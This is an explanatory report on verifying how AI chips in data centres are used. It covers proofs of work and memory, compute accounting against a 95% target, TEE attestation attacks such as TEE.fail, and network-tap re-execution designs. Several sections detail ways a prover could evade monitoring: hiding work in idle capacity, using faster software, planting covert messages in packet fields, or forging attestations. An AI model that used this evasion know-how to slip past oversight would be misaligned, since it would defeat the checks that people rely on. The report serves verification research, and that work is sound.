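# Proof of work and proof of memory for verifying how AI chips are used

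## What it means to prove how a cluster is used

When applied to AI chips, proof of work and proof of memory are protocols that the operator of a computing cluster uses to try to convince an outsider that the machines are running what the operator declared and have little capacity left for anything else. The outsider need not trust the chips, their software or the operator's logs. Cryptographers devised proofs of work in the early 1990s to deter junk mail, and digital currencies later made them famous. Most proposals for using such proofs in AI data centres date from 2025 and 2026.

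Suppose an agreement between two rival states allows a data centre with 10,000 AI chips to serve an approved language model to customers, but forbids it to train a new one. The company that runs the chips is the prover, and it wants to show that it is keeping to the agreement. Inspectors from the other state are the verifier, and they trust neither the prover's hardware nor its software. The prover gives them a declared workload, which is a statement of what the cluster is computing. In this case, the declared workload is inference on the approved model, on every chip, around the clock.

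Inspectors have to establish whether the approved model produced the recorded answers, and whether the chips did anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification in the same way, into checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. It counts both unreported work in known data centres and unreported data centres as undeclared use. Proofs of work and memory apply to the known data centres, where they aim to reduce the unaccounted capacity, which is the share of a cluster's computation or memory that the verified declared workload does not explain. No protocol run on declared machines can reveal a secret data centre, so finding one falls to chip registries and intelligence agencies.

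Political demand for tools to verify how AI chips are used grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let a government block risky training. Enforcing such a ban requires a way to tell whether a training run is under way, and existing law offers no model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Official and academic opinion is still fairly hopeful. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing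 power between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says that verifying data-centre rules could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* describes a cruder option, which is to switch off all the chips and check that the site draws little power, but this does not work if the agreement lets the chips keep serving customers.

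### Training, inference and the parts of a server

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for combining them with an input. Inference means using a finished model. The chips run a prompt through the weights and produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without changing the weights. Training produces the weights. The chips run example text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the text that actually comes next, calculate which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjust them all slightly, and repeat with new text. Training a large model takes weeks or months.

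Training and inference both consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which it accounts for over 90% of a language model's arithmetic. An inspector who learned only that the chips were multiplying matrices would therefore know almost nothing about whether the company was keeping the agreement. Training differs from inference in what it stores and what the chips send. It has to hold extra numbers for every weight, and when many chips share the job, they must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, whereas a cluster that serves a model sends out mostly short pieces of text.

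The chips are mostly GPUs, graphics processors that turned out to suit AI work. Each has general-purpose arithmetic units and tensor cores, which are circuits that do little except multiply small matrices very fast. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the same package as the processor, holds the weights and the working data. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at around three terabytes a second. A typical server joins eight such chips by fast links (NVLink, in Nvidia's case) and adds a conventional processor with ordinary computer memory (DRAM). The DRAM is usually larger than the HBM, but a GPU can access it at only tens of gigabytes a second. Solid-state disks hold still more but are slower. Network cables connect the server to other servers and the outside world.

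Data takes longer to reach a chip's arithmetic units when it is stored farther away. Several of the proofs for AI chips rely on measuring this delay, which can reveal that data came from a disk or a neighbouring server. A hidden training run needs computation, memory for its weights and data, and a connection for moving them. Removing any one of these stops the run, so some researchers try to deny it spare computation and others try to deny it spare memory.

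### Proof of work and proof of space in cryptography

Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed the original proof of work in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. A mail program would accept a message only if the sender had first solved a small computational problem derived from the message, its destination and the time. This problem, which they called a pricing function, has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check. In their illustration, solving it takes the sender 10 seconds and checking it takes the recipient a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand instances must also take about a thousand times as much work as solving one, even for a sender who prepares in advance.

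Dwork and Naor's simplest candidate uses square roots modulo a prime. Given a prime p and a number x, the sender looks for a number y whose square leaves remainder x when divided by p. With p = 23 and x = 13, one answer is y = 6, because 6² = 36 = 23 + 13. Checking y takes one multiplication. Finding it takes about log p multiplications with the best methods they knew of, so for a 1,024-bit prime the sender does on the order of a thousand times as much work as the recipient.

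*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler puzzle, first proposed in 1997, whose difficulty is easier to adjust. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Nobody knows how to control the output, so the sender tries one input after another until the hash begins with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the search takes 2ᵏ tries on average (about a million for k = 20). The recipient checks the result with one hash.

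Each try succeeds or fails independently of the others, so the sender's work is predictable only on average. The sender has about a 39% chance of finishing within half the expected number of tries, and about a 5% chance of needing more than three times the expected number. This makes elapsed time a noisy measure of effort. Setting many small puzzles instead of one large one reduces the noise, an improvement that Back credits to Juels and Brainard. Back also saw that an attacker could spend a year solving puzzles and present all the solutions on a single day. To prevent this, the checker issues a fresh challenge, a random number picked at the last moment, and accepts only solutions that incorporate it. Timed tests of AI chips use the same method.

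A prover can demonstrate storage instead of computation. *Proofs of Space*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, introduced the proof of space, in which the prover shows that it has set aside a given amount of disk. The obvious method is for the verifier to send, say, 100 gigabytes of random data and later ask for the bits at a few random positions. This works, but requires transmitting all 100 gigabytes. Dziembowski and colleagues instead have the prover generate the file from a short description. The prover could then delete the file and regenerate it for each question, so the scheme guarantees only that a prover who passes has either kept a certain amount of data between questions or spent a certain amount of time recomputing data at each one.

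It is hard to design a file that takes a lot of computation to rebuild. If the file is a lookup table for inverting a random-looking permutation of N values, for example, known trade-offs let a cheat do the inversion with only about √N time and √N storage. When the honest prover stores a trillion entries, the cheat needs only about a million of each. Dziembowski and colleagues instead fill the disk with hashes arranged as a graph. Each entry is the hash of several others, so rebuilding a missing entry means rebuilding the entries it depends on, and the entries those depend on in turn. In the stronger of their two versions, a cheat must either store a constant fraction of the file or spend time proportional to the length of the whole file in every round of questions. A closely related method, the proof of secure erasure, shows that a device has overwritten its memory.

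### From a floor to a ceiling

These classical proofs show that someone did at least a certain amount of work or set aside at least a certain amount of space. That is enough for a mail server, but the inspectors at the data centre need an upper limit on how much else the chips did.

A verifier can calculate an upper bound on undeclared computation by subtraction. If the cluster can perform at most C operations in a day, and the prover shows that W of them went into the declared workload, then at most C − W were left for other purposes. One target under discussion is to account for 95% of capacity.

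Subtracting the proven work from the cluster's capacity gives the right remainder only if both figures are accurate. Suppose the inspectors rate the cluster at 100 units a day and receive proof of 95, which leaves 5 unaccounted for. If the chips can deliver 110, the remainder is 15. If the prover knows a way to do the proven work with a fifth fewer operations, the work takes only 76 units, which leaves 24 even at the rated capacity. If other machines did part of the work, or these machines did it last week, the remainder could be almost anything. So a usable protocol needs a reliable figure for peak capacity and a task that can't be done in fewer operations than the verifier's own method requires. It also has to show that these chips did the work during the period being checked.

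The older applications worked even when the guarantees were loose. Dwork and Naor remarked that a broken pricing function does no great harm, because a cheat who sends few messages hardly matters and one who sends many will arouse suspicion. Theorists also routinely ignore constant factors. A theorem that forces a cheat to store "a constant fraction" of a file is a fine result for a digital currency, but in a cluster, a constant of one half would leave half the memory free for a secret training run.

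The kind of work matters as well as the amount. Monfared and colleagues point out that generic hash puzzles do not reliably engage the tensor cores, which a training run would use. A cluster that spent 95% of its day on puzzles would also serve hardly any customers. Dwork and Naor ended their paper by conceding that computing a pricing function "serves no useful purpose" beyond deterrence, and they wished for one that did. An AI data centre nearly requires such a function, because the approved model's own computations must account for most of the cluster's computing time. A proof of work whose computation somebody wants anyway is called a proof of useful work.

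### Why signed reports from the chips are not enough

Verification would be far simpler if chips could reliably report what they run. Modern processors come close with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's own operating system can't read or alter it. TEEs also provide attestation: when software starts, the hardware takes a measurement of it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check the signature before trusting the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's version as covering servers with several GPUs and encrypting the links between them. If these signatures could be fully trusted, the prover could attest that each chip runs the approved inference software, and much of the proof machinery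 would be unnecessary.

Attestations are open to doubt when the suspect owns the building. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including attestation keys. Whoever holds an attestation key can sign a false report that looks genuine. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that such keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. AMD acknowledged the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but plans no fix, because it considers physical attacks outside the feature's scope. Intel also described them as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). In September 2026 a different group disclosed another physical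 attack, which allowed attestations to be forged on Intel's systems. Both companies again placed it outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

This position is defensible for ordinary customers. A bank that rents a server wants protection from the cloud company's software, and it relies on the cloud company to secure the building. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a TEE is not designed to withstand a physical attacker, so its users must also trust whoever houses the machine. In an arms-control inspection, the prover houses the machine, so the verifier would have to trust the party it is inspecting.

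Even without physical attacks, attestation can't tell inspectors how a cluster is used, because it verifies software but not which machine they are connected to or how much of the chip is in use. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a connection meant for a genuine, attested server could end at a compromised one without the client's knowledge. Monfared and colleagues note that attestation can establish what is running, and in what isolation, without revealing how much of the chip is at work, and that a privileged host can reset or forge the counters that might reveal it.

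Better engineering may close some of these gaps, but inspectors would still have to trust whoever made the chip. Chinese inspectors can rely on a signature that traces back to an American manufacturer only as far as they trust that manufacturer to resist its own government, and American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. There is no accepted method for proving that a complex processor is free of hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues therefore count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips. The prover is also unlikely to let foreign inspectors attach an opaque device of their own to servers full of trade secrets. That leaves evidence that depends less on trusting anyone's chips: how long a computation takes, how much data a memory can physically hold, and whether an independent recalculation gives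 the same result.

### The covert adversary

None of this makes cheating impossible, but for many purposes it does not have to. Cryptographers used to design protocols against either a semi-honest adversary, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, who will do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) added a third between them. A covert adversary will deviate from the protocol in any way that helps, but only if it is unlikely enough to be caught. The model was intended for settings such as business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is embarrassing and damaging. A protocol's strength against such an adversary is measured by its deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and at most 1. Roughly, the honest side will detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

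How large the detection probability ε needs to be depends on the gain G from cheating undetected and the loss L from exposure. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, that is, if ε is below G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the break-even point is a 10% chance of detection. Repeated inspections raise the overall chance of detection. If a violation continues through twelve monthly inspections, each with an independent 10% chance of finding it, the probability that at least one does is 72%.

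This reasoning can fail when G, the benefit of cheating, is large. Aumann and Lindell explicitly assume that the adversary weighs the risk against the benefit, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret training run might accept a very high risk of being caught. Deterrence also weakens if a cheater can blame every anomaly on a faulty component, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for distinguishing accidents from deliberate cheating.

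### The arithmetic of random checks

Random checks are the cheapest way to produce a given chance of detection. Suppose the prover keeps a record of every request the cluster has served, and a share f of the records is false. If the inspectors draw one at random, it is sound with probability 1 − f. If they draw n independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

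1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 5% and n = 60, the chance of missing every false record is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the inspectors find at least one about 95% of the time. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 60 checks work as well on a billion requests as on ten thousand. To keep the same 95% chance when false records are rarer, the inspectors need about 3/f checks, which is about 300 when 1% of the records are false and about 3,000 when 0.1% are.

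The rule holds only if the prover cannot predict which records will be checked. The prover therefore has to commit to its records before the inspectors choose, for example by handing over a hash of each one, so that a record changed later would no longer match its hash. The rule also requires that checks never err. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the effective f drops from 5% to 2.5%, and 60 checks catch at least one false record with probability 78%. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check by accident, the same 60 checks raise at least one false alarm about 6% of the time.

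A more serious limit is that inspectors can sample only what the prover wrote down. A secret training run need not appear in the log of served requests, so inspectors could sample the log for years and find every entry true. To catch such a run, they have to add up the computation the true entries required and compare the total with what the chips could have done in the same time.

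## Accounting for 95% of a cluster's capacity

Researchers call this comparison compute accounting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it as an argument that a data centre's operator makes to inspectors. The operator lists the jobs its chips ran, gives evidence for each, and shows that too few chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer later proposed a threshold in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), which he wrote after about a week of study. He argues that verified work should account for more than 95% of the cluster's computation or memory.

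### Clymer's three steps

The inspectors start by confirming that the approved model really produced the cluster's output. To do this they copy the traffic on the network cables, draw a sample of the recorded requests and run them again. Next they estimate how much computation or memory all the requests needed, which they can do by noting how much chip time and memory the re-runs took. Finally, they estimate the most that the servers could have done and compare the two figures:

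unaccounted share = 1 − (verified work ÷ capacity)

A data centre with 10,000 chips has a capacity of 240,000 chip-hours per day. Suppose the inspectors recorded 410 million requests in one day, and re-running each request took an average of two seconds of chip time. The requests would then account for about 228,000 chip-hours, or 95% of capacity. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours are equivalent to running 500 chips for the whole day.

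Errors in the estimates of capacity and completed work compound. If the real capacity is 5% above the estimate, and the inspectors have credited the prover with 5% more work than its chips did, the true unaccounted share is 1 − 0.95/(1.05 × 1.05), or about 14%. With the same errors, a cluster that seemed fully accounted for would still have about 9% of its capacity unaccounted for. As Clymer notes, the error bounds on the inspectors' estimates determine how much of the cluster a developer could still use in secret.

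### Why the target is 95%

Slowing down the connections between chips, which conventional training depends on, would be simpler than accounting for the chips' capacity. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most promising options, and it doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips ran. If a group of chips can't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run, inspectors don't need to know exactly what the group computed.

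Clymer doubts that such limits would slow training much, because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Making the attempts is inference, which takes up a large share of the computation and needs little communication. Chips with slow connections could therefore still use spare time to contribute to a forbidden model. Compute accounting is meant to ensure that they have no spare time.

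The developer would still need other chips to adjust the weights, and might have them in a secret data centre. Clymer assumes that about 5% of a developer's computing power could be hidden this way. Past intelligence estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%, and Clymer expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but still hard. Clymer argues that once less than 5% of the declared cluster is unaccounted for, secret inference there gains the developer little, because the hidden chips already provide more computing power.

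The target depends on how many chips are hidden. If a fraction h of all chips is hidden, and a fraction u of the remaining capacity is unaccounted for, the fraction of total capacity available for undeclared work is h + (1 − h)u.

| Hidden chips | 10% of declared capacity unaccounted for | 5% unaccounted for | 1% unaccounted for | 0.1% unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
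| 1% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

With 5% of chips hidden, even a perfect proof would only cut the total from 9.8% to 5%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful about finding hidden chips. Its "Plan A" for an international agreement estimates that the unmonitored share of the world's computing power might be as low as 0.1%, the optimistic end of the group's 80% confidence interval. A 95% proof would then leave about fifty times as much spare capacity in declared clusters as in hidden ones, and proofs would have to account for 99.9% of capacity to make the amounts roughly equal. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since Clymer's refers to one developer or country and the AI Futures Project's to the whole world. Still, proofs for known data centres have to become tighter as governments get better at finding secret ones.

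The 95% target is a point of diminishing returns, and meeting it does not make a cluster safe. Five per cent of a million chips is 50,000 chips, and better algorithms would let a developer do more with them. Clymer estimates that if a proof this tight were in place, developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that worked around it, but does not apply this estimate to a period of rapid, AI-driven research.

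### Published speed and achievable speed

An obvious measure of capacity is the manufacturer's published peak speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compares it with the speed their code reached on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and their code reached 247 trillion, or 79%. On 8-bit whole numbers, the rating is 624 trillion and their code reached 308 trillion, less than half.

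Either figure can give the inspectors a wrong result. If they divide by the published peak, an honest cluster that runs this code all day has 21% of its capacity unaccounted for. Dividing by the speed that their own code reached would instead leave them unaware of the extra capacity a prover has with better code.

A chip also has no single capacity in operations per second. The A100's published peak ranges from 19.5 trillion for 32-bit numbers on the general-purpose units to 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers on the tensor cores. An A100 that spends half the day on declared 16-bit work could, in theory, perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could 16-bit operations in a full day. So the inspectors have to know which number format the declared work used, and allow for undeclared work in a faster one.

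Inspectors who distrust the manufacturer will also want to check the peak themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with reference chips or, for more precision, removing a chip's layers and scanning its circuits.

### Arithmetic units that wait for memory

Inference is hard to account for because it often leaves the arithmetic units idle. Processing the prompt keeps them busy, but to generate each token of the answer, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

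Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on a single H100. At three terabytes a second, fetching the weights from memory takes about 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak of about two quadrillion operations a second. The arithmetic units are therefore busy 0.3% of the time. If the chip serves 100 customers together, one fetch is enough for all of them, and the figure rises to about 30%. This calculation is illustrative and ignores other memory traffic. Baker and colleagues put utilisation in practice anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software.

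An honest inference cluster could therefore fall far short of accounting for 95% of its arithmetic capacity. The inspectors can't assume that the idle capacity is unusable, because another computation that needs little data from memory might be able to use it. A sound protocol has to show that no useful computation could run on the idle capacity, or give the arithmetic units extra work that the inspectors can verify.

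### Repeated operations and quiet hours

Chips also perform more operations than a workload requires. In training, they often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the inspectors credit only the declared figure, a third of what the chips did is unexplained, although the operator did nothing wrong. If they accept the larger figure without evidence, an operator whose chips repeated nothing could use that third for other work.

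Baker and colleagues would limit how many operations the chips may perform for each operation the model needs. A strict limit makes training less efficient, because chips repeat calculations for good reasons. Inference does not normally require repeated calculations, so the loss of efficiency mainly affects clusters that an agreement allows to do some training.

Demand also varies. An inference cluster might be 95% busy for sixteen hours a day and 40% busy overnight. Its average is then 77%, which leaves 23% of its capacity unaccounted for without any cheating. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which even high demand did not ensure high effective utilisation.

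One remedy is to count only the hours in which a chip is active. The operator switches off chips it doesn't need, and the inspectors confirm this with electricity meters on the servers. That works for predictable lulls, but operators keep some chips in reserve for sudden surges. Some also run their chips below full output because handling fewer requests at once gives each customer a faster answer. Baker and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason for low throughput and hope that inspectors could verify it by measuring response times.

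### Software faster than the inspectors know

The inspectors may also underestimate how fast the prover's software is. Suppose they time the declared requests with their own code, and the prover's code is 20% faster. The prover then finishes what the inspectors count as an hour of work in 60/1.2 = 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes, or 16.7% of the hour, free but counted as used. In general, software that is faster by a fraction s frees s/(1 + s) of the time. To keep the freed time below 5%, the inspectors must know the prover's speed to within about 5%, even if every other figure is exact.

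Baker and colleagues make the assumption about speed explicit in a formula for chip-hours:

accounted chip-hours = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the fraction of the chip's peak that the workload achieves. Suppose the 10,000 chips each have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and the inspectors have verified 3.28 × 10²³ operations in a day. If they assume 40% utilisation, the work accounts for about 228,000 chip-hours, or 95% of the 240,000 available. If they assume 48% because they suspect that good software could reach it, the same work accounts for only 190,000 chip-hours, or 79%, and an honest operator whose software runs at 40% would fail the test.

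The safer assumption for inspectors is the one that raises more false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and helping honest operators to reach it. Inspectors could base that figure on results for similar workloads or on theoretical models, but Baker and colleagues expect significant errors to remain. They also say that a faster algorithm might change the pattern of power use, from which inspectors could tell that their estimate was out of date. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make inference faster and to keep their methods secret, so it would be hard to keep the error to 5% or less.

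### Arithmetic, chip-hours and memory

Operations are the natural unit for an agreement that limits how many can be used in training. But an outside instrument can't count them directly, so Baker and colleagues consider estimating them from electricity use. Inspectors would measure the energy each chip uses over the day and multiply it by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio depends on the data, the number format and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls.

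Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work this uncertainty could conceal. In their model, a chip's total energy is the sum of three parts: the energy for declared operations, the energy for hidden ones, and an overhead for everything else. The inspectors know only the total and the number of declared operations, D. They have to accept any total that an honest run could have produced, so the energy readings allow as many hidden operations as

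[(r_max − r_min) × D + (E_max − E_min)] ÷ c_min

r is the energy per declared operation, E is the overhead, and c_min is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. The time left over from the declared work sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies.

On the A100, the energy per 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the hidden operation that used the least energy took 0.51, and the overhead varied by about 41 watts. The limit on hidden work is loosest when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Hidden work could then reach 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, which is possible because hidden 8-bit operations run faster. This is a worst case in which every uncertain quantity favours the prover at once. In experiments, the team showed that undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity could fit within the energy use of an honest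 run.

If the inspectors re-run the declared work on their own hardware, the limit falls to 34%. It drops to 7.1% if, in addition, hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the pieces of a real language model that the team tested. A narrower range for the overhead lowers it further to 5.9%, still just above the 5% target. But all three figures require the inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and they don't yet have a deployable method for finding it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at roughly 100%. The study covered one type of chip and used the chip's own energy counter, which an inspector could not trust.

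Power readings are better at distinguishing types of work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* mentions a classifier that used external power traces to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart on Nvidia H200 chips with 97% accuracy. Baker and colleagues propose counting the chip-hours whose power pattern matches the declared workload, but warn that someone might reproduce the pattern with less work. Kimpson and colleagues note that existing classifiers based on chip data lose accuracy when workloads are disguised, so results from cooperative tests are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work in an inspection.

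Chip-hours are easier to measure than arithmetic. Cloud companies bill by them, an electricity meter can show when a server is on, and inspectors don't have to choose which number format to count in. But inspectors do have to convert verified requests into time, and not knowing how fast the software runs causes errors in that conversion. Counting chip-hours instead of arithmetic therefore moves most of the uncertainty from the cluster's capacity to the declared workload.

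A cluster's memory has a definite size that faster software does not increase, but inspectors need a complete inventory because modern servers have memory in many places. *Memory Wipes*, a report on early tests from the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates the memory in each part of an Nvidia GB200 system and finds that some of it can't be wiped, for example because it holds drivers and keys. The memory needed for inference also varies with the number and length of requests, so a cluster will have empty memory when demand is low, even if its operator is honest.

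Clymer applies the 95% target to both computation and memory, but the comparison with hidden data centres is about computation. A group of 100 Nvidia B100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory. Five per cent of that is 960 gigabytes, enough for nine copies of the 100-gigabyte model that Clymer uses as an example of a near-frontier model. Having so little unaccounted memory would still limit how many requests a hidden model could handle at once, since each request needs its own memory. But ruling out a hidden model altogether requires leaving much less memory unaccounted for, and Clymer asks for more than 99.99% for memory wipes.

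### Cankaya's objection to aggregate figures

Even perfect accounting would give inspectors only a percentage. Naci Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), argues that aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, are too little evidence of whether a country is complying with an agreement. A cluster might spend 99% of its time on an approved model and the other 1% on harmless maintenance, and still break a rule about what customers may use the model for. Cankaya therefore wants evidence about each workload. Network taps would record a fingerprint of all traffic, and inspectors could later pick recordings at random and have them examined inside the data centre.

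However, records of declared jobs can't rule out undeclared ones, so the version of Cankaya's design that MIRI published lists resource accounting among its additional defences, alongside physical monitoring and memory wipes.

Detailed records could also make the accounting more accurate. Cankaya notes that to reproduce an output exactly, inspectors need to know the chip type, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips and how many requests each chip processed at once. Those details largely determine how fast the job ran. After confirming them, inspectors could simulate the prover's actual set-up instead of guessing its efficiency, then compare the expected number of tokens with the number the cluster delivered. If this works, it would reduce the error from unexpectedly fast software, which is among the hardest errors to remove by other means.

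### Feasibility and prototypes

Clymer judged which methods governments could put in place securely with a year's notice:

| Method | Clymer's judgement |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast links between racks | Yes |
| Limiting bandwidth | Yes, to about 100 kilobytes a second |
| Re-computing outputs | Probably, though it is unclear whether hidden messages can be kept below 1% of traffic |
| Wiping memory | Maybe impractical |
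| Proof of work or proof of memory | Probably practical, but with many snags and no robust demonstration |

Clymer promised another post on the problems in the last row. In a later edit to the essay, Clymer is more hopeful after further thought and conversations, considers it feasible to develop the stricter measures at short notice, and expects some prototypes within a few months. Clymer names proof of memory and the re-computation of outputs as probably workable. The edit does not mention proof of work, which is consistent with the difficulty of measuring how much computation a chip could have done.

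Several groups have since worked on parts of the problem. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors confirming outputs can simulate the chips in software to predict and reproduce the rounding differences that make them seem inconsistent. Monfared and colleagues built experimental timing tests that indicate how busy a chip is, and Amodo Design has tried out memory wipes. Cankaya also lists a forthcoming paper, "Computational accounting", whose method is to fill all of a machine's working memory with data from the verifier and then request random pieces of it under a deadline. These projects test individual components, but Clymer's threshold requires measuring a whole working cluster by adding up its declared requests and comparing the total with everything its chips could have done.

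## Checking declared work by re-running samples

In compute accounting, inspectors credit the prover only with work they have confirmed, so they first have to establish that the declared requests were real. The usual proposal is re-execution, in which a computer reruns a random sample of the recorded requests and compares the answers. This is difficult because the records contain customers' data and trade secrets, neither side trusts the other's electronics, and a chip can produce different answers to the same request depending on how busy it is.

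### One request from the cable to the verdict

Naci Cankaya's reference design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses the first two problems by separating the collection of evidence from its examination. Suppose a customer asks the approved model to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred chips over a cable that is their only link to the outside. A network tap on the cable receives all the traffic, including the request and the answer, as one stream of bytes. It cuts the stream into pieces without identifying where the request begins or ends, hashes each piece and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

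The verifier relies on the tap, so the prover needs assurance that the tap is not leaking secrets. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover checks the hashes by recomputing them from its own record of the traffic. The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. The prover's equipment also re-sends the hashes on its own schedule, in case their timing is being used to leak information. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment has not altered the hashes.

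The prover keeps the plain data and a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request. At any later date, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The data goes into a sealed auditing environment inside the data centre, which might be as small as three server racks. The environment holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set reassembles the request and answer, checks they match the hashes, and runs the model again. It can also check whether the agreement permits the model and the use. A result leaves the environment only if all the sets agree, and by default it contains little more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

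Re-running a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple computer in charge of each fast chip. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer that the prover declared, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the re-run gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and someone has to investigate. Cankaya leaves open how to investigate, treating this as a partly political question.

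### The cost of fingerprinting all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the tap in more detail. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit between the data centre and the outside world. Besides hashing the contents of the traffic, it would remove places where someone could hide a message. For example, network software can choose some fields in a packet's header freely, so the device would overwrite them with random numbers that the prover's and verifier's hardware generate jointly. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

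The team has not built the device, only simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. The team's case that the device is feasible therefore relies on precedents for its parts. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning equipment that works at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of programmable taps to record trading. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for some months.

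Storage looks affordable even on wasteful assumptions. The team assumed 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. The prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At early-2026 prices the disks would cost around €22.5 million, which the team estimates is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, though hashing longer stretches of traffic would greatly reduce that.

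Hashing longer stretches of tokens also protects the prover's secrets. A model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable packet, the verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and look up the token that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a determined verifier with one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens together or hashing about a hundred packets at a time.

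### What a clean sample establishes

Because the hashes fix the records, the sampling rule for random checks applies. If the inspectors re-run 3,000 randomly chosen requests and all the results match, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false, whatever the size of the fleet. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover fewer than one request in five million.

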